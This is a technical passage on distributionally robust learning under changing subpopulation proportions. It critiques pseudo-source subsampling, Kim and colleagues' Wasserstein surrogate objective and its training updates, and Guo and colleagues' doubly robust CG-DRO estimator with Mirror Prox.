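The simplest sources are recorded groups, such as hospitals, years or demographic categories. Kim and colleagues recommend using such groups where they are available.

However, the recorded groups may not be the groups whose proportions change. Suppose nursing-home patients make up between 5% and 20% of patients at the five hospitals. Suppose also that the earlier test result is equally common in nursing-home patients and patients from home, and that 40% of nursing-home patients with that result die, compared with 10% of patients from home. The death rate for patients with that result then ranges from 11.5% to 16% across the hospitals, and every mixture of the hospitals gives a rate in the same range. A hospital where half the patients come from nursing homes has a rate of 25%, which is outside the set even with no restriction on $\beta$. To cover every possible proportion,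 we would need one source made up almost entirely of nursing-home patients and another made up almost entirely of patients from home.

Groups can also come from the order of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of prices for twelve futures. They had more than half a million training examples and only 60 coefficients to fit. Least squares on the pooled data worked well early in the training period, much less well after that, and poorly on later test data. They then split the training period into three equal consecutive blocks and maximised the explained variance in the worst block. This model performed more evenly over time, and about as well on the test data as in training.

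Blocks work here because market conditions may persist for a while. Meinshausen and Bühlmann analyse a model in which the coefficients stay fixed except for occasional jumps to another of a few possible values. If the blocks are short compared with the stretches between jumps, and every value occurs often enough, then for each value at least one block probably contains only data generated with that value. But shorter blocks give noisier estimates. When the groups are known and equal in size, their error bound depends on the number of examples per group, as if we had only one group's data.

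### Latent groups

If nobody recorded the groups, we can try to infer them. ROME, the fairness method that scales its radius with $\sqrt K$, does this by *expectation-maximisation* (EM). Liu and colleagues assume that a person's sensitive attributes $s$, such as age or sex, affect the chance $\pi_k(s)$ of belonging to group $k$, and that each group has its own linear model of the outcome. EM starts from a rough assignment of people to groups and alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $k$, given both the attributes and the outcome:

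$$r_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k(s_i)\,\hat p_k(y_i\mid x_i)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j(s_i)\,\hat p_j(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The second step refits the membership model and each group's outcome model, using these probabilities as weights. When the parameters stop changing, ROME treats the groups as sources and combines their models with the DRoL formula.

In simulations with 8,000 people in four groups, this lowered the worst group's mean squared error from 36.56 with a pooled regression to 32.59 at the best radius tried. The data followed the assumed model exactly, but half of the initial group assignments were wrong. On three real datasets (law students, crime rates and a US census survey), EM sometimes failed to converge or found groups with almost the same coefficients. When the coefficients are almost the same, the set of mixtures shrinks almost to a point, and the robust model is close to the pooled regression.

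Liu and colleagues got better results on the real data from a second version of ROME, which trains several neural networks together with another network that sets their weights for each person. On the law-school data, its worst-group error was 0.813, against 0.827 for the best competing method that kept sensitive attributes out of the outcome model. But this version's weights vary with the input, and it has no ambiguity set over mixing vectors, so its success is not evidence for finding latent groups and then guarding against their mixtures.

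The outcomes so far were all numeric. The same algorithm can work with a classifier in each group, but a label with two values carries less information about group membership. If 25% of patients with some test result die, there could be two equal-sized groups with death rates of 10% and 40%, or 20% and 30%, or there could be just one group. No amount of data on that test result alone can distinguish these cases. Separating the groups requires using the attributes or assuming something about how each group's death rate varies across test results.

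Liu and colleagues mention earlier methods that use a classifier's mistakes to find hidden groups. Such groups can be useful for reweighting the training data, but they make poor source conditionals. In a group of misclassified cases, the label is always one that the classifier did not predict, so a model fitted to that group describes how we selected it rather than any real population.

### Random subsamples as sources

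Kim and colleagues don't need recorded or inferred groups. In all their experiments, they draw ten random subsamples with replacement from a single source dataset, each a fifth of the dataset's size. They treat these *pseudo-sources* as ten sources because some may resemble a single subpopulation.

The idea comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who propose random groups for data with no known structure. They prove that this works under the *Pareto condition*. The condition requires a set of coefficient vectors that is enough to determine the robust model and, for each vector in the set, at least one group made up entirely of examples that follow it. They add that the condition does not hold in general, and *Magging* also makes the use of random subsamples depend on it. Kim and colleagues cite Meinshausen and Bühlmann for their sampling scheme, but the two data examples in the cited paper use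 consecutive blocks.

Outliers are a case where random groups can work. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the examples are outliers and the rest follow one model, which is also the robust solution. A random group of $m$ examples contains no outliers with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. To have at least one clean group among $K$ with probability $1-\gamma$, we need

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{\log\gamma}{\log\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^m\big)}.$$

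(The published formula has $\log(1/\gamma)$ in the numerator, which makes the right-hand side negative.) With 1% outliers and groups of 100, seven groups are enough for a 95% chance. With 5% outliers, we need 505.

These clean groups consist of the majority. Protection against a growing minority requires a group made up of the minority, which is much less likely. The bird photographs of Kim and colleagues show how much less. Their source has 4,739 images, of which landbirds on water make up about 3.9%, and each subsample has 948. The expected number of landbirds on water in a subsample is 37, with a standard deviation of

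$$\sqrt{948\times0.039\times0.961}\approx 6.$$

Their share of a subsample is therefore about $3.9\%\pm0.6\%$, and across ten subsamples it would typically range from about 2.9% to 4.9%. The probability that a given subsample contains only these images is $0.039^{948}$, or about $10^{-1336}$. Even if each subsample had only two images, we would need almost 2,000 subsamples for a 95% chance that at least one contained only these images.

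Subsamples with nearly the same composition have nearly the same conditional distributions. In the nursing-home example, a minority share between 2.9% and 4.9% gives death rates between 10.9% and 11.5%. Mixtures of the ten subsamples stay within that range, but a target with equal shares has a death rate of 25%. The pseudo-sources therefore appear to offer very little protection against changes in the proportions. This is an inference from the sampling arithmetic, because Kim and colleagues do not report how much their ten conditionals differ.

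The target in the bird benchmark consists of waterbirds on land, a group that Kim and colleagues leave out of the source. Every land background in the source therefore appears with a landbird, in every subsample and for any choice of weights. The fitted models have to extrapolate to waterbirds on land, because the target is not a new mix of the source's subpopulations.

### An alternative explanation: averaging

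The ten fitted models can still differ more than the ten distributions do, because a regression with 2,048 features and 948 images depends a good deal on which images were drawn. These differences are estimation noise. Averaging the models can reduce that noise, but this is a separate benefit from combining different distributions.

*Bagging* fits a model to each of many random samples drawn with replacement and averages the predictions with equal weights. *Magging* explains that this reduces variance when the data are homogeneous. Kim and colleagues' procedure closely resembles bagging. At $\varepsilon_2=0$, the mixture is the plain average of the ten models, and the final classifier trains on the averaged predictions for the target images. With a larger radius, the worst case favours mixtures with high entropy, so it tends to give weight to the less confident models, which softens the labels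 that the final classifier learns from. Either the averaging or the softening could improve accuracy even if no mixture is close to the target's conditional distribution.

In the paper's experiments on two digit tasks, accuracy was noticeably lower with both radii at zero than with moderate values, and increasing either radius generally helped. Equal-weight averaging is therefore probably not the whole explanation. But softer labels and better coverage of the target would explain a benefit from $\varepsilon_2$ equally well. Comparing random subsamples with the same number of equally sized subsamples of deliberately different composition could separate these two explanations.

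### How many pseudo-sources

Kim and colleagues tested different values of $K$ on one task, with labelled MNIST digits as the source and 100 unlabelled USPS digits per class as the target. On a small labelled target set, accuracy rose as $K$ went from 2 to 7, then levelled off at 89% to 91% for the larger values of $\varepsilon_2$. Test accuracy also rose until about $K=7$ and stayed between 84% and 86% from $K=8$ onwards. In their main experiment, they report 92.1% for the same task with $K=10$ and do not explain the difference. They chose $K=10$ as a compromise because each pseudo-source needs its own fitted model, so computation grows linearly with $K$.

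They interpret the rise as a sign that a small $K$ fails to capture the variety of conditional distributions in the source. Averaging the models would produce a similar curve. If their errors were independent, the variance of the average would be $1/K$ of a single model's. Going from 2 models to 7 would cut that fraction from 0.50 to 0.14, and doubling to 14 would cut it by only another 0.07. Subsamples of this size almost never isolate a subpopulation, so if the benefit came from the ones that do, there would be no reason for it to level off at seven.

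Kim and colleagues also chose $K$ without target labels, by five-fold cross-validation on the source. Accuracy on the held-out images levelled off from about $K=9$. But those images have the same mix of subpopulations as the training images, so the test measures accuracy only at unchanged proportions. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used a more demanding test to choose the number of blocks for a set of company reports in date order. They repeatedly split the reports into two halves, fitted the robust model to blocks of the first half, and measured the lowest explained variance among five consecutive blocks of the second half. If conditions changed over time, the five blocks reflect those changes, and a better score is evidence of robustness to them.

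## Training the classifier against the worst mixture

After fitting the conditionals $\hat p_k$, we can train a classifier against their mixtures. Kim and colleagues do this by repeating three steps. They move the target inputs in a direction that raises the classifier's loss, shift weight towards the sources with the largest losses, and then adjust the classifier to reduce the resulting loss. The quantity they minimise only approximates the worst-case loss, and can be too low or too high.

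### A set with two radii

Their ambiguity set limits the mixing vector and the target inputs separately:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{Q:\ q(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\hat p_k(y\mid x),\quad \beta\in\Delta,\quad \|\beta-\bar\beta\|_2\le\varepsilon_2,\quad W_\infty(Q_X,\hat P_X)\le\varepsilon_1\Big\}.$$

$Q_X$ is the distribution of the inputs under $Q$, and $\hat P_X$ gives equal probability to each of the $N$ observed target inputs. The condition on $\beta$ restricts it to the Euclidean ball described earlier. When $\varepsilon_1=0$, $Q_X$ must equal $\hat P_X$, so only the mixing vector $\beta$ can vary.

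$W_\infty$ is the *infinite-order Wasserstein distance*. We can turn one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place, and $W_\infty$ is the length of the longest move under the plan that makes this longest move as short as possible. A distribution is therefore within $\varepsilon_1$ of the observed inputs if we can reach it by moving any number of the inputs by at most $\varepsilon_1$ each, where we may split an input's probability between several places within that distance.

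The more common first-order distance limits the average move instead. With 100 inputs and a limit of 0.1, one input could move a distance of 10 if the others stayed put. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), show that for the same radius, the worst-case loss under the infinite-order distance is never larger than under any other order. The main advantage of the infinite-order distance is computational, because each input has its own limit and we can search for its worst move separately.

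Kim and colleagues measure distance between features, $\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2$, because distances between raw images are often less useful. Two copies of the same bird photograph, one shifted by a few pixels, can have very different pixel values. A sensible $\varepsilon_1$ therefore depends on the scale of the features, and a value that works for one network may be far too small for another.

They say they let the inputs move because a small sample may represent the target poorly, but $W_\infty$ covers only some of the ways this can happen. Suppose the target has two equally common kinds of image whose features are at least 5 apart, and a sample of 56 images contains 31 of one kind and 25 of the other. Correcting the proportions means moving about 5% of the probability across the gap. The first-order distance between the sample and the target may be as small as 0.27, but $W_\infty$ is at least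 5. A larger sample does not solve this, because $W_\infty$ stays at 5 or more unless the proportions match exactly. The set therefore protects against small changes to the observed inputs, but not against a sample with the wrong share of each kind.

### Replacing distributions with soft labels

The worst case over $\mathcal{Q}$ ranges over infinitely many distributions, so Kim and colleagues look for an objective that they can compute. They keep the feature map fixed and train a classifier that uses only the features. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid z)$ for the probability that it gives to label $y$ at features $z$, and

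$$\ell(z,v)=-\sum_y v_y\log\pi_\theta(y\mid z)$$

for its cross-entropy loss when the label has probabilities $v$.

For given weights, the mixture of the fitted conditionals at $x$ is the *soft pseudo-label*

$$y^\circ(\beta,x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\hat p_k(\cdot\mid x).$$

The label $y^\circ(\beta,x)$ is "pseudo" because nobody observed it, and "soft" because it spreads probability over the labels instead of picking one. The loss is linear in the label probabilities, so the expected loss at $x$ is $\ell(z(x),y^\circ(\beta,x))$, which can be computed without drawing labels at random.

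To deal with the moving inputs, Kim and colleagues use a result from Staib and Jegelka, which they restate for any function $g$ of the input:

$$\max_{W_\infty(Q_X,\hat P_X)\le\varepsilon_1}\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[g(X)]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{x':\,\|z(x')-z(x_i)\|_2\le\varepsilon_1} g(x').$$

In words, each observed input goes to the worst place within its reach, and we average the results.

Searching over images $x'$ is awkward, so they search over feature vectors $z'$ instead, including vectors that no image produces. This can only raise the maximum. The result is the *surrogate objective*:

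$$\max_{\beta\in\Delta,\ \|\beta-\bar\beta\|_2\le\varepsilon_2}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|z'-z(x_i)\|_2\le\varepsilon_1}\ \ell\big(z',\,y^\circ(\beta,x_i)\big).$$

Kim and colleagues state as a proposition that the surrogate is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over $\mathcal{Q}$. If that were true, a small surrogate would guarantee a small loss on every distribution in the set.

### The label stays behind when the input moves

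The proof has a gap. In $\mathcal{Q}$, the label of a moved input follows the mixture at its new position, so the function $g$ in the lemma is $\ell\big(z(x'),y^\circ(\beta,x')\big)$. The surrogate moves the features to $z'$ but keeps the original input's soft label, $y^\circ(\beta,x_i)$.

A small example shows that this can break the bound. It has one source, so $\beta$ has no effect, and two target patients with estimated death rates of 10% and 40%. The two patients' features are within $\varepsilon_1$ of each other, and these are the only positions available.

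| Predicted death rates for the two patients | Worst-case loss over $\mathcal{Q}$ | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.984 | 0.655 |
| 10% and 40% | 0.673 | 0.768 |
| 25% and 25% | 0.727 | 0.562 |

In the first row, the worst distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ puts both patients at the second position, where 40% die and the classifier predicts 10%. The surrogate also lets the first patient move there, but keeps that patient's death rate at 10%. Since the classifier predicts 10% at both positions, the move doesn't change the surrogate's value, which is too low in this row and in the third.

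The surrogate also changes which classifier ranks best. Of the three, the one that reproduces the estimated rates has the lowest worst-case loss over $\mathcal{Q}$, but the one that predicts 25% for both patients ranks best under the surrogate, because the surrogate penalises any difference between predictions at neighbouring positions, even where the fitted conditionals differ.

In Staib and Jegelka's original result, the function depends on an input and its label, and the adversary moves only the input, so each example keeps its own label. The surrogate does the same with soft labels, so it is a valid bound for a different set of distributions. To sample from a distribution in that set, we draw a target input, draw its label from the mixture at that input, and then shift the features by up to $\varepsilon_1$ without regard to the label. This describes measurement error well, as in the earlier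 example of a machine that reads every blood value slightly high, where the patients' chances of dying stay the same. It is a poor fit for patients who really are slightly sicker than those in the sample. If $\varepsilon_1$ is meant to cover target inputs that a small sample missed, the second situation is the relevant one, because those inputs have their own label distributions.

We can bound the error. Suppose a move of at most $\varepsilon_1$ changes the soft label by at most $\eta$ in total variation distance, whatever the weights, and that the loss lies between 0 and $M$. Then

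$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(z(X),Y)\big]\ \le\ \text{surrogate}+M\eta,$$

where the label $Y$ counts as a soft label with all its probability in one place. The proposition as stated holds if $\eta=0$, which means that the conditionals are constant within each ball. That may be nearly true of digits, since a 7 with a slightly thicker stroke is still a 7. It is not exactly true of logistic regressions on the same features, because their probabilities change whenever the features move in a direction that matters to them. If a regression's log-odds change by 3 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, a move of 0.6 is enough to turn a death rate of 10% into one of 40%.

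This is easy to fix when the conditionals are logistic regressions. Their probabilities depend only on the features, so we can make the bound hold by recomputing the soft label at $z'$ and including it in the search for the worst move. The fix is harder when the conditionals come from CDAN or STAR, because those methods train the feature map $z$ further, and the resulting models may not give a probability for an arbitrary vector $z'$.

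### How much the search over features adds

The published version of the paper has a remark about the step from images to feature vectors that was not in the version submitted for review. In it, Kim and colleagues first state that the surrogate "can be strictly smaller than the original objective", which contradicts the proposition. The inequality they give as the reason goes in the opposite direction, since a search over all vectors in the ball finds a maximum at least as large as a search over the features of real images. "Smaller" is presumably a slip for "larger". The surrogate can in fact be smaller, as the table shows, but only because of the labels. The published version corrects neither point, and it calls the derivation a "proof", where the submitted version called it a "rationale".

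Kim and colleagues argue that the search over features adds little. Images may lie on a thin surface in the space of all pixel values, but they expect a deep network to spread out their features, so that the features of real images nearly fill each ball. They support this by citing the Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular score for generated images, which they take to assume that features vary in every direction.

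This is weak support, because points can vary in every direction of a space without filling it, as the points of a circle do in the plane. The features of a standard ResNet-50 are also averages of values that cannot be negative. If many of an image's features are close to zero, most of the ball around it consists of vectors with some negative entries, which no image can produce. The surrogate may therefore prepare the classifier for impossible inputs, which would make training more cautious than necessary but, unlike the problem with the labels, would not put the bound at risk.

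With $\varepsilon_1=0$ both problems disappear, and the surrogate equals the worst-case loss over the mixtures.

### The three updates

Before training, we can compute each target input's features and the label probabilities that each fitted model gives it. For 1,000 target digits, ten pseudo-sources and ten classes, that is 100,000 probabilities. We then no longer need the labelled source data. Each iteration draws a target input $x_i$, or a batch, and updates the features, the weights and the classifier in turn.

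**Features.** Starting from $z_i=z(x_i)$, the algorithm takes a step of size $\eta_z$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the step is longer than $\varepsilon_1$, projection onto the ball shortens it to that length:

$$d_i=\eta_z\nabla_z\ell\big(z_i,y^\circ(\beta,x_i)\big),\qquad z'_i=z_i+\min\Big\{1,\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\|d_i\|_2}\Big\}\,d_i.$$

For a linear classifier with two labels, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the soft label, times the classifier's coefficient vector. Suppose the soft label gives a patient a 25% chance of death, the classifier predicts 40%, and the coefficient vector has length 2. With $\eta_z=1$, the step has length $0.15\times2=0.3$. The step raises the predicted chance of death to 55% and the loss from 0.612 to 0.747. If $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.2, the projection shortens the step, and the loss rises only to 0.692.

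The printed algorithm takes one such step per iteration, always from the original features. If the classifier already predicts the soft label of 25%, cross-entropy is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and the features do not move, even though a move of 0.2 in either direction would raise the loss. As the classifier's predictions approach the soft labels, the steps get shorter, and $\varepsilon_1$ may stop having any effect.

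Taking several steps from a random starting point in the ball would avoid this. The *fast gradient sign method*, a common one-step attack on image classifiers, avoids very short steps by using only the signs of the gradient's entries and moving as far as the limit allows. When Staib and Jegelka compared training methods on MNIST, training against the iterated version of this attack gave the lowest error under attack. They used hard labels, so we can't infer from their comparison how much a better search would help here.

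**Weights.** Write $L_k=\ell(z'_i,\hat p_k(\cdot\mid x_i))$ for the loss at the moved features under source $k$'s labels. Kim and colleagues update the weights by *exponentiated gradient ascent*, as Sagawa and colleagues do in Group DRO:

$$\tilde\beta_k=\frac{\beta_k\exp(\eta_\beta L_k)}{\sum_{j}\beta_j\exp(\eta_\beta L_j)}.$$

The new weights maximise $\beta\cdot L$ minus $1/\eta_\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current weights. They have the same form as the worst case over a KL ball, with the current weights as the reference and $\tau=1/\eta_\beta$. The weights stay positive and sum to one.

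If $\tilde\beta$ is farther than $\varepsilon_2$ from $\bar\beta$, the algorithm moves it straight back towards $\bar\beta$ until it reaches the edge of the ball:

$$\beta=\bar\beta+s(\tilde\beta-\bar\beta)=(1-s)\,\bar\beta+s\,\tilde\beta,\qquad s=\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\|\tilde\beta-\bar\beta\|_2}<1.$$

Projecting onto the ball gives a weighted average of two mixing vectors. Its entries are therefore non-negative and sum to one, so it stays in the simplex.

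Take losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, uniform starting weights, $\eta_\beta=1$ and a ball of radius $\varepsilon_2=0.1$ around the uniform vector. The exponentials of the losses are 1.221, 1.649 and 2.226, which sum to 5.096.

| Stage | Weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 |
| After the exponentiated step | 0.240, 0.324, 0.437 | 0.559 |
| After projection | 0.266, 0.326, 0.407 | 0.542 |

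The exponentiated step ends 0.140 away from uniform, so the projection multiplies the change by $0.1/0.140\approx0.715$. The resulting loss equals the largest loss in the ball to three decimals.

The update is less exact for larger balls. The exponentiated step measures change by KL divergence and the projection by Euclidean distance, so repeating them does not generally lead to the worst weights in the ball. For example, if the losses stay at (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.6, the weights settle near (0.07, 0.11, 0.82) after repeated steps of size 1. Their loss is 0.73, slightly below the worst loss of 0.743 found earlier for that ball. Using the closed form for the worst weights could remove this difference.

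A single input or batch gives only a noisy estimate of the losses $L_k$ over the whole target, which is a reason to keep $\eta_\beta$ small. As long as no projection occurs, the exponents add, so 100 steps of size 0.01 have the same effect as one step of size 1 with the average of the 100 loss vectors.

**Classifier.** The algorithm recomputes the soft label with the new weights and takes an ordinary gradient step on the classifier's parameters:

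$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(z'_i,\,y^\circ(\beta,x_i)\big).$$

This pulls the prediction at the moved features towards the soft label of the original input. As the classifier improves on one source's labels, its loss on that source falls and another source may gain weight, so the soft labels keep changing during training.

### Stability and convergence

Kim and colleagues tested how the updates behave when the source is Street View house numbers and the target is MNIST, with $\varepsilon_1=0.6$, $\varepsilon_2=0.4$ and batches of 128 images. They recorded the norms of the gradients with respect to $\beta$ and $\theta$. In one set of runs, they kept the classifier's learning rate at 0.001 and set the weights' rate to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. In the other, they kept the weights' rate at 0.01 and varied the classifier's over the same three values. They repeated each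 setting 20 times.

Both norms fell smoothly at every learning rate, with little variation between runs. Min-max training can oscillate or diverge, and these curves would probably have shown either problem. The test is therefore good evidence that training is numerically stable on this task, but not that the algorithm found the best robust classifier.

The gradient norm for $\beta$ is especially hard to interpret. Because the objective is linear in $\beta$, its gradient is the vector of losses, $(L_1,\dots,L_K)$. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the norm is 0.964 whether the weights are uniform or the worst possible. A falling norm therefore means that the classifier's losses are falling, not that the weights are approaching the worst case.

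The gradient norm for $\theta$ measures only how well the classifier fits the current soft labels. In the earlier example, with one input, the full simplex and $\varepsilon_1=0$, two sources give label 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. At uniform weights the soft label is 0.55. A classifier that predicts 0.55 has a zero gradient for $\theta$, and its losses under the two sources are 0.618 and 0.758. The robust solution predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 under both sources. Its gradient for $\theta$ is also zero at the worst-case weights. The gradient norm for $\beta$ is nearly the same in both cases, 0.978 at the uniform weights and 0.980 at the robust solution. The algorithm would still change the uniform weights, but we couldn't tell from either norm that it needed to.

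That example is convex and has one solution. If the classifier has several layers, the loss is not convex in $\theta$, so a small gradient can also occur at a saddle point or at a local minimum with a much higher worst-case loss than the best one. The inner search over features is also non-convex, and if it stops early, the training loss understates the surrogate.

Kim and colleagues cite the convergence analysis for Group DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues prove convergence only for the convex case and rely on experiments for neural networks. The Group DRO analysis also does not cover the search over features or the projection onto a Euclidean ball. A linear classifier on fixed features would make the outer problem convex if we solved the search over features exactly. In CG-DRO, Guo and colleagues use such a classifier with fixed inputs and apply Mirror Prox, an algorithm for convex problems.

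We can check a trained classifier more directly by holding it fixed, computing its loss under each source's labels, finding the worst weights from the closed form, and searching for the worst features with many steps from several starting points. This gives a lower bound on the surrogate, because a better search might find features with a higher loss. If we skip the feature search, we get the exact worst-case loss over the mixtures.

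We can judge the trained classifier by comparing its worst-case loss with the highest average entropy of any mixture in the set, which we can estimate from the stored probabilities. As we saw, no classifier can guarantee a loss below this entropy. In the example with one input, the highest entropy is 0.693, so the classifier that predicts 0.55, with a worst-case loss of 0.758, is at most 0.065 from the best possible. If the gap is small, training has come close to the optimum, even for a non-convex network. A large gap could be due to poor optimisation, a classifier too simple to represent the mixture, or the extra caution that $\varepsilon_1$ adds.

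## Differing input distributions and statistical precision

The training procedure above treats the fitted conditionals as correct, so any error in them carries over to the classifier. In CG-DRO, Guo and colleagues correct most of this error and work out how precisely a given amount of data determines the robust classifier. They do this for a simpler problem, in which the target inputs stay fixed, the mixing vector can be anywhere in the simplex, and the classifier is linear.

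### One vector per source

With two labels, a linear classifier gives label 1 the probability $e^{\theta^\top x}/(1+e^{\theta^\top x})$, where $\theta$ holds one coefficient for each of $d$ inputs. Its cross-entropy loss on a case $(x,y)$ is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\theta^\top x}\big)-y\,\theta^\top x.$$

The label appears only in the second term, which is linear in $\theta$. Averaging over the target inputs, with labels from the mixture, therefore gives the objective

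$$\min_\theta\max_{\beta\in\Delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\theta^\top\mu_k+S(\theta),$$

$$\mu_k=-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\big[p_k(1\mid X)\,X\big],\qquad S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\log\big(1+e^{\theta^\top X}\big).$$

$S(\theta)$ is the same for every source, and we can estimate it from the target inputs alone. Source $k$ matters only through $\mu_k$, a list of $d$ numbers. For example, if one of the inputs is the constant 1, the matching entry of $-\mu_k$ is the share of the target's patients who would die if source $k$'s death rates applied to them. With $C$ labels, there are $C-1$ coefficient vectors, and $\mu_k$ has $d(C-1)$ entries.

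This makes estimation easier because we need only the right averages, not the right death rate for every patient. Correcting $\mu_k$ corrects the loss of every linear classifier at once.

### Correcting the fitted conditionals

If source $k$ had the same input distribution as the target, we could estimate $\mu_k$ by averaging $-Y_iX_i$ over the source's labelled cases. When the distributions differ, this average reflects the source's patients instead of the target's. The target inputs are unlabelled, so we have no data that pair them with source labels.

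The obvious remedy is to fit a model $\hat p_k(1\mid x)$ to the source and average its predictions over the $N$ target inputs. Any error that the model makes on typical target patients then goes straight into the estimate. Guo and colleagues estimate this error from the source's own labels and subtract it:

$$\hat\mu_k=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_k(1\mid x_j)\,x_j\;-\;\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\hat\omega_k(x_i)\big(y_i-\hat p_k(1\mid x_i)\big)x_i.$$

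The first sum runs over target inputs and the second over the $n_k$ labelled cases of source $k$. The *density ratio* $\omega_k(x)=q(x)/p_k(x)$ is large for inputs that are more common in the target than in the source, so the second sum gives most weight to source patients who resemble target patients.

Suppose again that 10% of patients are old at the source hospital and 80% at the target. At the source, 5% of young patients and 40% of old ones die. With these rates, $0.2\times5\%+0.8\times40\%=33\%$ of the target's patients would die. A model fitted to the source, which has few old patients, predicts a 30% death rate for them, so its average prediction over the target is only 25%. Compared with the source's labels, its predictions are correct on average for young patients and 10 percentage points too low for old ones. Old patients are eight times as common in the target, so the correction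 is $0.1\times8\times10=8$ points, which raises the average prediction to the correct 33%.

If we wrongly estimate the ratio as 6 instead of 8, the correction is 6 points and the estimate is 31%. The error is now 2 points instead of 8, because a ratio that is a quarter too low leaves a quarter of the model's error in place. In general, the bias that remains after the correction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\hat\omega_k(X)}{\omega_k(X)}\Big)\big(p_k(1\mid X)-\hat p_k(1\mid X)\big)X\Big].$$

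This is an average of the product of two errors, so it is zero if either estimate is exact. The property is called *double robustness*. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) uses doubly robust estimators for other averages over a population whose input distribution differs from that of the training data.

The estimator is a case of *double machine learning*, which *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes as a general approach to estimating a quantity that depends on *nuisance functions*. These are functions we have to estimate but are not interested in for their own sake, here the source conditional and the density ratio. Economists often use the approach to measure the average effect of a treatment, as in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov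 and colleagues, 2017).

The correction fails if we compute it on the cases used to train the model. A flexible model may fit its training labels almost perfectly, so its errors on them are close to zero and there seems to be nothing to correct. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by splitting each source's cases into two halves, fitting the model on one half and measuring its errors on the other, then swapping the halves and combining the results.

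To estimate the density ratio, Guo and colleagues train a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If it gives an input a probability $s$ of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is $s/(1-s)$ times the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs. With 1,000 source inputs and 10,000 target inputs, a probability of 95% gives a ratio of $19\times0.1=1.9$. (They use the same split into halves here.)

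### How good the two estimates must be

The remaining bias is negligible only if the product of the two root-mean-square errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of cases in the smallest source. This happens if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. When $n$ is 10,000, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01.

This requirement is weaker than it would be without the correction, but flexible methods can still fail to meet it. Ahrens and colleagues warn that many guarantees do not cover standard software with default settings, and that no known method reaches $n^{-1/4}$ for a function of many inputs without some simplifying structure. Guo and colleagues quote a rate for random forests (averages of many decision trees) that depends on how many inputs affect the label. The error shrinks as $n^{-0.26}$ if one input matters, but only as $n^{-0.09}$ if five do. The density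 ratio must then be estimated more accurately to compensate, which is possible if a simple logistic model describes it well.

The method also needs *overlap* between the inputs of each source and the target. If a kind of patient occurs in the target but never in a source, that source has no labels to check the model's predictions for such patients. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the density ratio is bounded. Even with overlap, large ratios make the correction noisy, because a few source cases get most of the weight. The factor $1+\chi^2$ from Mohri and colleagues' error bound also measures this loss of precision, with $\chi^2$ now comparing the target's input distribution to the source's.

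In the simulation that compares CG-DRO with Group DRO, the target's mean differs from the sources' by 1 in each of four inputs. The factor is then $e^4\approx55$, so 2,000 source cases correct the model about as precisely as 37 cases with target inputs would. In the main tests of the confidence intervals described below, the mean differs by 0.2 in each of 20 inputs, so the factor is only $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about how the intervals perform when the target differs strongly from the sources.

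### Mirror Prox

Once we have $\hat\mu_k$ and an estimate of $S$, we have to solve the min-max problem. The objective is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $\beta$, so we look for a *saddle point*, a pair $(\theta,\beta)$ where $\theta$ minimizes the objective given $\beta$ and $\beta$ maximizes it given $\theta$.

If both players take gradient steps at the same time, they may circle around the saddle point. Suppose one player picks $x$ to make $xy$ small and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The saddle point is at $x=y=0$. With steps of size 0.1, each step increases the players' distance from it by about 0.5%, and after 100 steps they are 1.6 times as far away as when they started.

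*Mirror Prox* looks one step ahead. Each iteration has three parts:

1. From the current $(\theta,\beta)$, take a trial step. This is an ordinary gradient step for $\theta$ and the exponentiated step described earlier for $\beta$, with $\theta^\top\hat\mu_k$ in place of $L_k$.
2. Compute the gradients at the trial point.
3. Go back to $(\theta,\beta)$ and take the actual step with those gradients.

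The final answer is the average of the trial points. In the game above, looking ahead reduces the distance to 0.61 times its starting value after 100 iterations. Guo and colleagues save time by reusing each trial point's gradients for the next trial step, so each iteration needs only one new set of gradients.

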